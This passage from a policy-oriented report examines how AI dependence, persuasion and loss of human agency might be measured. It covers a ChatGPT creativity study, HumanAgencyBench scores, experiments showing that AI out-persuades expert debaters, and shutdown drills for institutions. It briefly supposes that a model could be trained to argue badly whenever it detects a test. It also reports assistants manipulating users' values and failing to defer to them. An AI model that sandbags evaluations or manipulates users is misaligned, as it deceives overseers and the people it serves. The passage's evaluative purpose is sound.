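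*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a small experiment in which 61 students did creative tasks over five days, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT improved performance while students had it, but the improvement had gone when they worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30. Their ideas, however, remained unusually similar. Someone worried about lock-in would expect the similarity to outlast the benefit in this way.

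Persistence alone doesn't show the cost of reversal, because nobody had asked the students to become more original. An experimenter could combine this design with Jo and Raghavan's by withdrawing the AI and then raising an originality bonus until the group's ideas were as diverse as before. The bonus required would measure the cost of reversal, but only for habits of thought, and an institution could be much harder to restore.

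Computer scientists who study planning define reversibility more exactly. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) separates the best-case and worst-case costs of reversing an action that has several possible outcomes. To get the best-case cost, one finds the cheapest way back from each outcome and takes the highest of those figures. In the paper's shopping example, cancelling an order that hasn't shipped costs 3 and the harder case costs 12, so the best-case cost is 12. The worst-case cost has no limit, because one step can fail and send the process round in a loop.

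The same distinction would be useful for a ministry that lets AI decide benefit claims. If its experienced staff could train replacements in a year, the best-case cost of returning the work to people is a year's salaries and training, which a finance office could estimate. Once the last experienced employee leaves, new staff have nobody to teach them, and attempts to restart the work may fail repeatedly. The ministry could track whether its staff can still do the work by switching the AI off for a week and measuring how many claims they decide correctly. A full shutdown would show whether the whole office could cope, which a small monthly sample of unaided cases would not.

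### Scoring how assistants treat human agency

Testing the AI itself, as evaluators do for cyberattacks, would be more convenient. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models this way, using 500 artificial user messages for each of six behaviours. An AI grader started each answer at 10 points and made deductions. For instance, an assistant asked to help a student think through a problem lost 7 points if it gave away the solution.

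| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Find out what is missing from a vague request | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
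| Encourage learning | Guide the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer's models scored best on every measure. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Scores also changed a lot between versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current products.

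Sturgeon and colleagues checked the grader against 468 people. Its scores agreed better with the average human score (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual people's scores agreed with the average of the others (0.32). This is reassuring about the grader but less so about the concept it measures, because people disagreed a good deal about what supports agency. For example, an experienced user may find clarifying questions a nuisance, and some adults want an AI companion.

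A high score is also a poor measure of a model's influence on society. Each test covers one reply to one message, and the score is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Some good behaviour could even reduce diversity. For example, if one assistant corrected everyone's mistakes, its own mistakes would spread just as widely.

The benchmark also covers only people who talk to the assistant, but gradual disempowerment is largely about people who are affected by AI systems without using them. If a company replaced its whole accounts department with an AI system that scored 100%, the benchmark would not measure the effect on the former accountants, because they would have no conversations with the system.

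The scores are more useful for showing developers' choices. Anthropic's score for social boundaries fell sharply, which showed that its older models could do something its newer ones usually didn't. An auditor could ask why. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a target. Ending every answer with a question, for example, might raise a model's score without helping anyone.

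### A persuasion contest between AI and people

Researchers now use randomised experiments to measure AI persuasion, which was once a vague worry about what AI might do to public opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Britain's AI Security Institute supported the work.

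In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for all but the randomly chosen online workers.

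| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

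The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

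The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

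### From a changed mind to a damaged democracy

A campaign's overall effect would depend on how many people it reached. If it persuaded 5% of voters to have one such conversation, average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.6 points at first, and the shift would shrink to about 0.1 points several months later. A rival campaign using the same AI might cancel out this shift. Repeated conversations could have a much larger effect, but the experiments didn't test whether effects accumulate.

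Even a large and lasting change of opinion wouldn't necessarily harm a democracy, since campaigns exist to change people's minds. The harm depends on whether the claims were true, whether people could also hear the other side, and whether they could change their minds again. The experiments measure persuasion, but the EU requires signatories to assess manipulation, which involves distorting what people believe.

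Hackenburg and colleagues also describe a structural risk that would remain if every party had the same AI. The company that supplies it could decide which positions it will argue for, and how well. An average over all topics would hide this, but testers could reveal it with a fairly simple change to the experiment, having the same model argue for and against each policy and comparing the results. A consistent difference would not prove that the company intended to favour one side, because some policies have better arguments, but the company would have to explain it.

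### Which results could trigger action

The table applies the four tests of a proxy to these designs and to the proposed shutdown drill.

| Design | Construct validity | Hard to game? | Who could act? | Trigger level | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations of the loop | Poor, because the design builds in the loop | Results depend on the modeller's choices | Nobody in particular | None for real populations | Neither |
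| Diversity in chat records | Weak, because it counts subjects | No, if companies choose the records | The developer | None | A warning |
| Writing and group experiments | Good for similarity, poor for permanence | Results depend heavily on the set-up | Developers and employers | None | A warning |
| HumanAgencyBench | Fair for single replies | No | The developer | None | A warning |
| Persuasion experiments | Good for persuasion, poor for harm to democracy | Fairly, with secret topics | The developer | Performance of skilled people | A threshold for models |
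| Shutdown drills | Good for one institution | Fairly, without advance notice | The institution | Time to restore the service | A threshold for institutions |

The formal model gives an exact trigger, which is reached when the product of its two weights is 1, but nobody has measured those weights for a real population. Persuasion experiments offer a more practical trigger because they compare AI with people. Leading models already persuade better than expert debaters, so a rule triggered at that level would apply to them immediately. The rule could require modest steps, such as outside tests of whether a model argues equally well for opposing parties. A developer might train a model to argue badly whenever it detected a test, so testers would need to choose unfamiliar topics and pose as ordinary users.

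For an institution, the trigger could be a deadline. A law might require a benefits office to restore 80% of its normal service within 30 days of losing its AI supplier, and to prove it can do so in an unannounced drill every two years. Legislators would have to choose both figures by judgement, and the drill itself would delay some people's payments. But an office that failed would learn that it had come to depend on its supplier while it might still have enough experienced staff to reduce that dependence.
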